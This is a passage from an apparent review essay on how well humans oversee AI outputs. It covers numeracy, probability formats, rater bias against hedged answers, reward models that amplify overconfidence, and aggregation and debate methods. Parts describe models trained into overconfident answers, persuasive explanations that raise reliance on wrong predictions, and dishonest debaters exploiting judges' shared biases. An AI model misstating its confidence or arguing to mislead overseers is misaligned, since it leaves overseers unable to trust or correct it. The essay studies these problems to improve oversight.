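The difficulty of the problems may explain much of the disagreement. If a problem is so hard that less numerate people nearly all fail in either format, only numerate people can show an improvement. Brase and Hill make this point about several of the studies. On easier problems, less numerate people have more room to improve than those who were already doing well.

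Garcia-Retamero, Cokely and Hoffrage (2015), in *Visual aids improve diagnostic inferences and metacognitive judgment calibration*, asked 108 patients at four Spanish hospitals, most without a university education, to interpret three medical tests. All of the patients received natural frequencies, and half also received a grid of small squares that showed how many people had the disease and how many tested positive. Patients with the grid got 55% of the answers right, compared with 32% for those without it. Nearly all of the gain was among the less numerate patients, but with so few patients, the difference in gain between the less and more numerate was only just statistically significant.

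Garcia-Retamero and colleagues also report that the grid made less numerate patients better judges of their own accuracy. On average, patients believed they had got 72% of the answers right, and neither the grid nor numeracy changed that belief significantly. The gap between belief and performance shrank from about 40 percentage points to about 17 because performance improved. Since the grid didn't lower patients' confidence, an overseer who still got the answer wrong with such a grid would probably be just as confident as before.

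### Words and numbers

AI systems often express uncertainty in words rather than numbers. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested how well people understand such words when given definitions. Its 1,202 participants in the United States and Canada first saw NATO's scale for intelligence reports, in which "likely" means 60 to 90% and "unlikely" means 10 to 40%. They then read an analyst's forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. The forecast contained a word, a numerical range or both. Half of the participants who received only a word had seen the scale's terms without the percentages. All participants estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

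| Format of the forecast | Estimates within NATO's range | Estimates of about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 6% |

Among participants who saw only a word, the median estimate was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". About one in nine of them answered 50% and gave no range around it, as if the word had no numerical meaning for them. Adding a word to the numbers did not help. Participants who chose to look at the scale again before answering understood the words better, but not as well as people who had received numbers.

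Numeracy also mattered, correlating at 0.18 to 0.24 with the three measures of agreement. For the measure in the table, that implies a gap of roughly 18 percentage points between people one standard deviation above average in numeracy and people one below. Replacing words with numbers raised agreement by 29 points. The numerical task was easy, though, since participants only had to choose a figure inside a range shown on the screen, and three in ten still failed.

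These participants read an intelligence forecast, not a model's answer. But if raters treat words the same way, a model that carefully distinguishes "likely" from "unlikely" will get little credit for it, because many raters will take both to mean "I don't know". Raters may also dislike hedges for reasons unrelated to understanding them. In the bridge example, a rater would learn more from a note that the model gets about 6 in 10 such dates right than from the word "probably".

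### From understanding a probability to acting on it

An overseer who understands a probability still has to decide what to do about it. Grounds's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (2016), studied this step with a game about road maintenance. Participants had a limited budget and decided each night whether to pay for salt on the roads. If they didn't and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a large penalty. Salting was worth the cost whenever the chance of freezing was above 17%.

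The overseer with the flagged output faces the same kind of choice. At a 15% chance of harm, investigating is worthwhile if missing a harmful output is more than about six and a half times as bad as having to investigate.

Grounds ran three experiments. In the last and largest, 695 people recruited online each received one of four types of forecast, and their pay depended on their decisions. Their choices led to an average expected loss of $1,053 when they saw only a predicted temperature, $1,032 when they also got advice on whether to salt, $1,020 when they got the probability of freezing, and $1,012 when they got both the probability and the advice. People who saw a probability also trusted the forecast more. Participants still responded poorly to low probabilities. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, they failed to salt 60% of the time, though advice reduced this error.

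More numerate people made better decisions, even with some forecasts that gave no probability. In the first and third experiments, numeracy predicted better decisions with every kind of forecast, including the bare temperature. In the second, which used students, it did so with every kind except the bare temperature. Grounds concludes that numeracy helps people weigh costs and choose a strategy, as well as read a forecast. This challenges the view that presentation matters more than skill, because a clearer forecast can't supply a strategy, although explicit advice may.

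The evidence on harm is more favorable to this view. Some forecasters fear that probabilities will confuse less numerate people and worsen their decisions. Grounds analyzed roughly the least numerate quarter of participants separately and found no significant difference between the formats in any of the three experiments. In the third, these people tended to do better with a probability than with the temperature alone. The groups were small, with 58 people in the second experiment, so the experiments could have missed a modest harm or benefit. The results don't support withholding probabilities from less numerate overseers.

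### Experiments with AI uncertainty

Several studies have tested similar ideas on people who use AI advice. Like overseers, the participants had to decide when to believe an AI system, though they were not rating outputs to train a model.

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, asked 445 people to make predictions about individuals, such as whether a student would pass a course. Some worked alone, some saw an AI system's prediction, and some also saw how uncertain that prediction was. Seeing the prediction improved accuracy a lot. Seeing the uncertainty as well improved it slightly more, though this effect only just reached statistical significance. People who saw the uncertainty were also more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong.

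A second experiment, with 600 people, compared four ways of drawing the uncertainty. Marusich and colleagues had expected more detailed pictures to work better, but all four worked about equally well. Once a display is clear, further changes to it may therefore matter little.

The displays also did little to help people catch the AI system's mistakes. Of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty in the first experiment, 7 were more accurate than the AI system, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only its prediction. Everyone else would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction. Marusich and colleagues used the correct answers to make sure the uncertainty figures were good, which a developer cannot do for new cases.

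*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), which compared four ways of presenting a model's uncertainty, gives more support to natural frequencies. With calibrated confidence shown as a frequency, people were more willing to switch to the AI system's suggestion when the system was more confident. But in all four formats, people still gave up their own answers too readily when the suggestion was wrong.

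Another approach is to explain what the numbers mean. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* tested this with 205 online workers, who used a tool that tracks how links spread on social media. Each worker judged whether one link was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign. The tool reported figures such as the share of posts that came from the most active 10% of accounts. All the workers learned how the tool calculated its figures, and half also read an explanation of the gist of those figures. For example, it explained that a link's presence on many platforms may be a sign of a campaign.

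The explanation helped workers distinguish the coordinated link from the uncoordinated one. On a seven-point scale, workers without the explanation rated the clearly coordinated link about one point higher than the clearly uncoordinated one, compared with about two points for workers who had it. Workers with the explanation also gave higher ratings to a third link, for which the evidence was ambiguous, but that increase was not statistically significant. However, the explanation included why the figures mattered, not just rephrased figures, so some of the benefit may have come from added knowledge.

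Numerate workers were much better at reporting the tool's figures correctly, but numeracy did not predict how workers rated the links. The analysis combined the ratings of all three links, and a good judge should rate one link high and another low, so it does not show whether numerate workers were better at telling the links apart. The result is therefore weak evidence that numeracy stops mattering once people have to judge what the figures mean.

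### Hedges in the right and wrong places

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) is the most direct test of whether hedges help people catch an AI system's mistakes. The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person who could not see the board described a piece, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked one and placed it. The study's 210 participants read these exchanges and decided whether to accept each move. About 36% of the moves were correct.

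Poelitz and colleagues kept the moves the same and changed what participants saw. Some read the system's original message, which was often vague. Others also read a precise description of the piece it had chosen. A third group read the description with a hedge added for about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. In another version, the same hedge appeared wherever the model's reported beliefs were most uncertain. A final group read the original message but could see the board.

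| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Precise description | 79% | 57% |
| Description, hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Precise descriptions helped by letting them compare the chosen piece with the one requested. Well-placed hedges helped further. Acceptance of the wrong moves that carried a hedge fell from 59% to 34%, and participants did about as well overall as those who could see the board. Presentation can therefore make a large difference even when the judges are the same.

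The model's own uncertainty was a much worse guide to where the hedges should go. Of the moves it marked, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so placing hedges at random would have done nearly as well. Acceptance of correct moves that carried a hedge fell from 87% to 49%, a larger drop than for hedged wrong moves, although Poelitz and colleagues did not test this figure for significance. Participants treated the hedges as meaningful in both versions and had no way of knowing which kind they were reading.

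### When the number itself is wrong

The main objection to the presentation view, illustrated by the puzzle experiment, is that presenting a number well doesn't make it accurate. If a model's stated confidence is 90% but its answers are right 60% of the time, a clear icon array will only help people understand the wrong figure. Overseers may learn to discount the model's confidence if they see how its answers turn out, but the display doesn't show how much to discount it.

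A developer can sometimes correct a confidence number before showing it. Poelitz and colleagues read GPT-4.1's confidence directly from the probabilities it gave to each possible choice. This confidence averaged 97%, but only 53% of the moves in the full set of recordings were correct. The researchers then applied a single correction that made all the probabilities less extreme, which lowered average confidence to 53%, matching the accuracy. The Brier score improved from 0.44 to 0.27, still slightly worse than the 0.25 from giving 53% for every move. The correction didn't make the model any better at telling its correct moves from its wrong ones.

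A display that shows no AI confidence can also contain wrong figures. Suppose the monitor's false alarm rate was 5% on the developer's test data but is 10% in actual use. The monitor then wrongly flags 99 of the 990 harmless outputs, so 9 flags in 108 are right, or about 8%. Or suppose the false alarm rate is correct but only one output in 1,000 is harmful. Among 10,000 outputs, the monitor then flags 9 harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are right. In both cases, an overseer who correctly understands a screen that still shows 9 in 59 will think about 15% of flags are right, which is far too high.

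Someone, not necessarily the overseer, has to notice that the rates may have changed, and seeing how much that would matter takes some skill with probability. A developer could employ a few specialists to check the figures and design the displays that everyone else uses. But raters who compare ordinary answers usually have no such figures, so a better format can help them only if the developer first measures how often the model is right.

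## The view that preference and deference matter more than skill

On the preference view, overseers misjudge uncertainty even when they understand it. Raters mark down hedged answers because they find them unsatisfying, users accept answers that come with a fluent explanation, and people scrutinize unwelcome evidence more than welcome evidence. If so, teaching overseers arithmetic would change little. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalize answers that admit uncertainty, and that models trained on their choices learn to produce what looks like knowledge. Most of the evidence comes from AI training data or from people using AI advice, but the research on how prior beliefs affect people's treatment of evidence comes from general psychology.

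### Hedges in the texts that raters chose

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this bias in four public datasets used to train an open reward model. Each dataset consists of pairs of texts, one chosen and one rejected. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly rarer in the chosen texts (2.72% against 2.95%). Raters therefore had a small bias against hedges but none in favour of emphasis, and leaned towards text with neither.

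Readers still take plain text as confident, though. In an experiment by the same team, 25 people saw the opening words of an AI system's answer to a hard trivia question and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on both emphatic and plain openings about 90% of the time. When the opening contained a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

The counts don't prove that raters dislike hedges. Writers and models tend to hedge when they are unsure, and unsure answers are more often wrong, so a rater who cared only about accuracy would also reject more hedged texts. In another of the team's experiments, participants played a 50-round game in which hedges appeared only on wrong answers, and they got feedback after each round. After the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth as likely spammers, the remaining participants made the right choice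 97% of the time, which suggests that people can use hedges well. To test whether raters dislike hedges themselves, researchers would have to show them the same answer with and without a hedge.

### How a small lean in the ratings can grow

Even a slight bias could matter, because training can enlarge it. If 60 of 100 raters in the bridge example choose the flat answer over the hedged one, the reward model will score the flat answer about 0.4 higher. At this point, the reward model only reflects the raters' preferences.

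The next step trains the main model to earn high scores without drifting too far from how it behaved before. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the formula for where this training would end if it ran to its optimum. For two possible answers, it implies:

ratio of flat to hedged answers after training = ratio before × e^(score gap / β)

The number β sets how heavily the training penalizes drift. The results below assume that the model began by giving the two answers equally often.

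| β | Flat answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

With a light penalty on drift, a model can end up almost never hedging although four in ten raters preferred the hedge.

Real reward models can amplify the preferences in their training data. Zhou and colleagues tested the open reward model trained on their four datasets, and it gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Taken literally, the gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged openings means that raters would prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time, a much stronger preference than the data show. The test used opening words with no answer after them, which is unusual input for a reward model, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

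In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two versions of each complete answer, one with a high confidence score of 7 to 10 and one with a low score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the high-confidence version, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer. Preference datasets generally contain no such scores, so the raters had never judged them, and the reward models must have applied a pattern learned from something else, such as tone.

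This is a problem for the preference view, because some of the bias may not be a human preference. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found the same kind of mismatch for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, but did not test hedges. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared people's choices between the versions with those of reward models. Exaggeration correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

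The older evidence on the last step fits the view. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3 and Llama 2 models hedged more than they used emphatic language before training on human ratings, and did the reverse afterwards. Leng and colleagues asked several models to rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were more spread out before training on preferences and bunched near the top afterwards.

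### Recent reward models and the models trained on them

Recent reward models still have the bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five models scored hedged wrong answers below unhedged wrong ones, whereas an unbiased model would score them higher because the hedge warns the reader. The models' accuracy at picking out the right answer also fell by 22.6% on average when that answer was hedged.

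It is less clear that the bias reaches finished models. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model on one of those five reward models, its stated confidence did not change. When they also deducted points for length, the answers became shorter, as intended, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open trivia questions. They conclude that suppressing one bias can push a model towards exploiting another. They tested only one model, with 3 billion parameters, and its reward model was the best of the five at matching confidence to correctness in Fein and colleagues' tests. The result shows that a biased reward model doesn't always produce overconfidence, but it provides little evidence about the largest systems, whose developers mostly keep their reward models private.

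Developers can also reduce the bias without changing the raters. Fein and colleagues located a direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging and removed it. The penalty on hedges shrank in all five, and average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. Leng and colleagues adjusted the scores during training instead. One of their methods strips out the stated confidence, scores the answer alone and then computes

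adjusted score = score + 2 × (score − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

with confidence running from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above the recent average gains 0.8 if the model stated 90% confidence, and one that scores 1 point below loses 0.8. Confidence then pays only on better answers. This lowered calibration error compared with standard training and needed no new human ratings.

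### Explanations and reliance on wrong answers

Deference is a separate problem from disliking hedged answers. An overseer who defers accepts an answer because the system seems reliable, and a good explanation may encourage deference.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 online participants. Each made 20 predictions about individuals, such as whether a student would pass a course or a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70% of cases. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also read the model's explanation, which was neutral, persuasive, or written after the researchers asked for propaganda with logical fallacies.

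Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but participants followed the model significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The propaganda seemed to put some people off. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as on right ones, which explains why following a mostly accurate model more often didn't improve accuracy. Participants learned after every choice whether they had been right, so not knowing the model's record can't fully explain these results.

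Every participant in the experiment also took a test of risk literacy drawn from Cokely and colleagues' work, so the results could have shown whether skill protects people. Marusich and colleagues report no analysis by test score in the paper or its appendices, but they have made the data public.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. People who read the model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's confidence moved closer to the model's and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who rate forecasts by their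 written rationales may also be swayed by length.

That last result is hard to reconcile with a fixed dislike of uncertainty, because these people were willing to use hedges once the hedges were informative. The default explanations had misled them by leaving out the uncertainty, which fits the presentation view better.

People can keep deferring to an AI assistant that is always wrong, especially without feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed questions of science, logic and probability with an assistant that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When they got feedback after each conversation, people learned to follow the assistant that was always right more often (67% of the time) than the one that was always wrong (21%). Without feedback, the assistant that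 was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. Raters mostly work without feedback, as do many judges in oversight experiments.

The people who resisted best scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard. This trait differs from both numerical skill and a taste for confident answers. But it resembles the habit of checking, which numeracy tests may partly measure, so the result also gives the skill view some support.

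### Motivated numeracy

Ellen Peters, one of the psychologists behind the skill view, also co-wrote a challenge to it. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argued that numerate people can be more biased than others on political questions, because they are better at finding reasons to reject an unwelcome result. They gave 1,111 American adults a table like this one, showing results from an invented trial of a skin cream.

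| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Of the 298 people who used the cream, 223 improved (75%), compared with 107 of the 128 who didn't use it (84%), so people did better without it. The largest number, 223, makes the cream look effective. Most participants got the answer wrong, and the more numerate did better. Other participants saw the same four numbers as counts of cities where crime went down or up, with or without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. For each topic, half saw the column headings swapped, so the correct answer to the handgun question was that the ban reduced crime in one version and increased it in the other.

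With the handgun table, people were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. The difference was about 25 percentage points among less numerate people and about 45 among highly numerate people. Kahan and colleagues think numerate people accept their first impression when they like it and do the division when they don't. Less numerate people mostly keep their first impression either way.

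A floor effect could produce some of this. People who can't do the division will usually miss the correct answer whether or not it suits their politics, so politics can make little difference to their results. The same problem complicated the research on whether natural frequencies help less numerate people.

Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that politics biased people's answers but did not find that numeracy enlarged the bias. When they made participants consider competing interpretations of the table before choosing, highly numerate people were more likely than others to pick the correct one even though it contradicted their beliefs. Kahan and Peters disputed the failure to replicate and reported a successful replication of their own. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A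 preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, found no clear evidence for the effect.

Political bias in reading data is therefore better established than the claim that numeracy makes it worse. Ballarini and Sloman's second result is more useful for oversight, since a rater comparing two answers often already has competing interpretations on the screen. A red-teamer working out from a table whether a favourite safety measure reduced failures has no competing interpretations to look at, and is in a situation closer to that of Kahan and colleagues' participants.

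### Raters who contradict themselves

The preference view assumes that raters have preferences, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't reflect stable ones. In one dataset, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, a rater gave a harmfulness score of 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a near-identical request with different wording.

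The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme and compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied within random sets of that rater's scores. They counted raters with high variation as inconsistent. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each request and labelled the request harmful or harmless by majority vote. Their main finding was that removing the inconsistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of requests.

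The detailed counts make that figure doubtful. Verdicts changed for 17 requests, or 11.3% of 150, when only consistent raters voted, and for 11 when only inconsistent raters did. The two counts total 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine them, although it could also be based on fewer than 150 requests.

The measure of inconsistency also has a weakness. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests ranging from harmless to dangerous, so two requests on the same theme can deserve very different scores, and a discerning rater may look inconsistent. Pairs of requests with nearly the same meaning are better evidence. For these, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points, but there were only three such pairs.

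If the measure is sound, the errors would not cancel out. Consistent raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average than inconsistent raters did, so a developer who mixes the two groups gets milder verdicts than the consistent raters would give. Age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted which raters were inconsistent. But Li and colleagues list no numeracy test among the traits they measured, and their raters judged harm, not probability, so numeracy might still predict consistency when raters compare hedged answers.

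Comparisons between two answers are also unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, a person with an 80% chance of picking a particular answer each time would be this consistent, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Because one person's choices vary this much, a study needs many comparisons per rater to detect a modest effect of numeracy.

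### An experiment to separate preference from inability

Defenders of the skill view can reply that preference and inability coexist and are easy to confuse. A rater who takes "probably" to mean about 50%, as many of Mandel and Irwin's participants took "likely", will reject a hedged answer as uninformative. This looks like a dislike of hedges in the ratings, but the cause is a misunderstanding. Preference and inability can also reinforce each other, if people who find hedges annoying never learn what they mean.

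Researchers could tell these explanations apart by extending the test suggested for the log-odds model, in which raters of known numeracy compare answers that differ only in stated confidence. For example, one answer might say "certain" and the other "60% sure", and the rater would be told how many in 100 such answers are right. The better choice is the answer with the lower expected Brier score.

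| Answers that are right | Score if "certain" | Score if "60% sure" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in 100 | 0.40 | 0.24 | "60% sure" |
| 70 in 100 | 0.30 | 0.22 | "60% sure" |
| 80 in 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | equal |
| 90 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.18 | "certain" |
| 95 in 100 | 0.05 | 0.17 | "certain" |

A rater who understands the numbers and has no preference for either answer will switch from one to the other when the stated accuracy reaches 80 in 100. A rater who dislikes hedges would switch earlier, perhaps choosing "certain" at 65 in 100. A rater who can't use the numbers would show no clear switch, because the stated accuracy would have little effect on their choice.

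A rater who uses the probability scale unevenly, as Winman and colleagues suggest some people do, might also switch at the wrong point. The researchers could therefore explain the scoring rule to all the raters and pay half of them according to it. Payment gives people a reason to set aside a dislike, but it doesn't teach them to read probabilities. If payment moves the switch back to 80 in 100, the cause was preference. If more numerate raters switch more sharply but at the same wrong point, both sides are partly right.

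An easier first step would be to reanalyse the public data from the experiment on explanations and check whether participants with higher risk literacy were better at rejecting the model's wrong predictions. With 80 people for each type of explanation and 20 choices per person, the analysis could detect only a large difference.

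## The view that groups, procedures and machine help make individual skill less important

An oversight system can be more reliable than the people in it, which is one reason developers train reward models on thousands of comparisons rather than on one rater's opinion. Supporters of this view think developers can go further by combining judgments in better ways, giving each overseer a smaller question, or having a model do the calculations. If this works, most overseers won't need to be good with probability. The evidence comes from statistics, forecasting and experiments on AI oversight, though the judges in many of those experiments were models.

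### What averaging removes and what it keeps

Suppose several raters each estimate the probability that an answer is right. Part of the error is a bias, b, that all the raters share. The rest varies from rater to rater around zero, with standard deviation s. Averaging n estimates leaves the shared part as it was and divides the variance of the rest by n, provided the raters err independently. So:

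expected squared error = b² + s²/n

Suppose b is 0.1, meaning that the raters' estimates are 10 percentage points too high on average, and s is 0.3. One rater then has an expected squared error of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. For the average of nine raters it is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and adding more raters cannot bring it below 0.01. A more skilled rater with b = 0.05 and s = 0.1 would have an expected squared error of 0.0125 alone. More raters can therefore make up for less skill here, but it takes 36 of the weaker raters to match the one skilled rater.

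Some effects of low numeracy are mostly noise. Half of the men at the American clinic got the sweepstakes question wrong, but their wrong answers varied, so the most common answer was still correct. By contrast, base-rate neglect led 71.6% of the German family doctors to the same large overestimate in the mammogram case. If nine such doctors answered independently, their median answer would be that far off about 92% of the time, more often than a single doctor's. Averaging doesn't remove shared overconfidence either. If every rater is 90% confident in answers that are right 75% of the time, their average confidence is also 90%.

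A developer can subtract a shared bias once its size is known, but measuring it means comparing past estimates with what turned out to be true.

### Panels that make the same mistakes

Raters can also err together without leaning the same way on every question. A fluent wrong answer may fool most of them, and a clumsy right answer may put most of them off. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

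expected squared error = b² + (s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

| Raters | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| 9 | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| No limit | 0.010 | 0.028 |

With a correlation of 0.2, nine raters are worth 9/2.6, or about 3.5 independent ones.

Model judges do worse than that. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar result for smaller models,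 with the best panel of three beating the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

Human errors may be less alike. Kohli lists between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes for people on three sets of questions. But the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 human annotators, so any mistake that most people share would count as correct. The figure therefore cannot reveal shared mistakes, which matter most for low numeracy.

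A group's composition therefore matters as well as its size. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster whose errors differ from everyone else's can add more than a stronger one who repeats what the group already has. A developer who hired only highly numerate graduates from similar courses might reduce s and b but raise ρ. No study has measured this trade-off among raters.

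### Talking it over

Discussion might remove errors that averaging keeps, since one person can point out another's mistake. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals alone, discuss them with a partner, and score them again. They compared each researcher's preferences with those of two others who had not been in that discussion. Preferences held with strong confidence matched the others' 59% of the time before discussion and 68% afterwards. Averaging the partners' first scores gave 57%.

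In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. But each agreement percentage is based on only 44 to 70 comparisons, so the improvement may be due to chance. Researchers can also agree on a mistake, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgment.

Discussion can also lead groups to abandon the right answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) set up panels of model judges and instructed some members to start from a false belief. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, because judges in the minority tended to give way whether or not they were right. Simple voting was safer than forced consensus. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven varied models but did not improve it in panels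 of seven copies of one model.

### Why debate should ask less of the judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. They reasoned that a judge could settle a question too hard for the judge to answer alone if two capable advisers argued for opposing answers, because each adviser would have a reason to expose the other's errors.

Suppose two advisers disagree about the result of a 1,000-step calculation, and the judge has no time to check every step. The judge asks both for the result at step 500. If they disagree there, the error lies in the first half; otherwise, it lies in the second. Each round halves the disputed part, so after ten rounds the judge has only one step to check. In complexity theory, a judge with limited computing time who hears one adviser can settle the problems in a class called NP. If the judge instead hears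 two advisers debate, and both play perfectly, the judge could settle the problems in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is almost certainly much larger.

The same approach could help a judge who is poor at probability. In the earlier monitor example, one adviser might argue that a flagged output is 90% likely to be harmful, and the other might reply with the counts of correct flags and false alarms. The judge would then only have to check those counts, which takes some numeracy but far less than solving the problem unaided.

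Debate depends on the honest debater being able to find the flaw and the judge recognising it. A dishonest debater may make an argument too tangled for either side to locate the error, and later theoretical work has looked for rules that prevent this. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that systematic errors by the judge could also let a dishonest debater win. If most judges neglect base rates, for example, a debater trained to win will learn to make arguments that omit them. Debate could then make the judges' shared bias worse, whereas averaging their judgments would only preserve it.

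### Debate as a source of reward labels

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weaker model label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong, as it might to produce training rewards. The stronger model wrote an answer and argued for it. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed and why, while consultancy had no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with answers a computer can check.

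The researchers scored the judges with F1, which combines the share of wrong answers a judge caught with the share of its rejections that were justified. They computed the same score for right answers and averaged the two. They also read samples of transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had checked the answer for itself.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
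|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and had no significant effect in the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, which is useful because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added no measurable benefit.

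Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats its statement as a claim to check. Neither condition held in the two pairings that failed, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The second condition resembles a habit of slowing down and checking, which numeracy tests may partly measure. If this condition also matters for people, the judge's skill still matters under a good procedure, because judges without that habit get nothing from the critic.

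But no people took part, and five pairings of models are too few to establish a general rule. Programs can be checked by running tests, while a rater reading a hedged forecast has no comparable check. Model judges may also be poor stand-ins for people. Carro and colleagues found that people's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics rose after debates. On the same topics, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

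### Forecasters with machine help

Forecasting offers better evidence about people, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether machines could improve human forecasts of world events. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one team's system over eight months of 2019. Its 547 online workers answered questions such as the future price of petrol in Nairobi, and some of them could see statistical projections from past data. A separate group of 538 had no such help. The system's best combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.3065 on the scale from 0 to 2, against 0.3398 for the unaided group's best combination, a reduction of about 10%.

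Most of that gain came from the human forecasts and the way the system combined them. Adding machine forecasts at the final stage accounted for only about 3% of the gain, although this excludes anything the workers learned from seeing those forecasts earlier. Benjamin and colleagues found that seeing machine forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. They inferred this from the better end of each group's scores and did not test skill separately.

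The system worked in part by identifying skilled forecasters. It gave more weight to forecasters with good records and to those who wrote longer rationales with more sources. In a simulation, regularly dropping the least accurate forecasters improved the Brier score from 0.397 to 0.376, while dropping a similar number of forecasts at random worsened it slightly.

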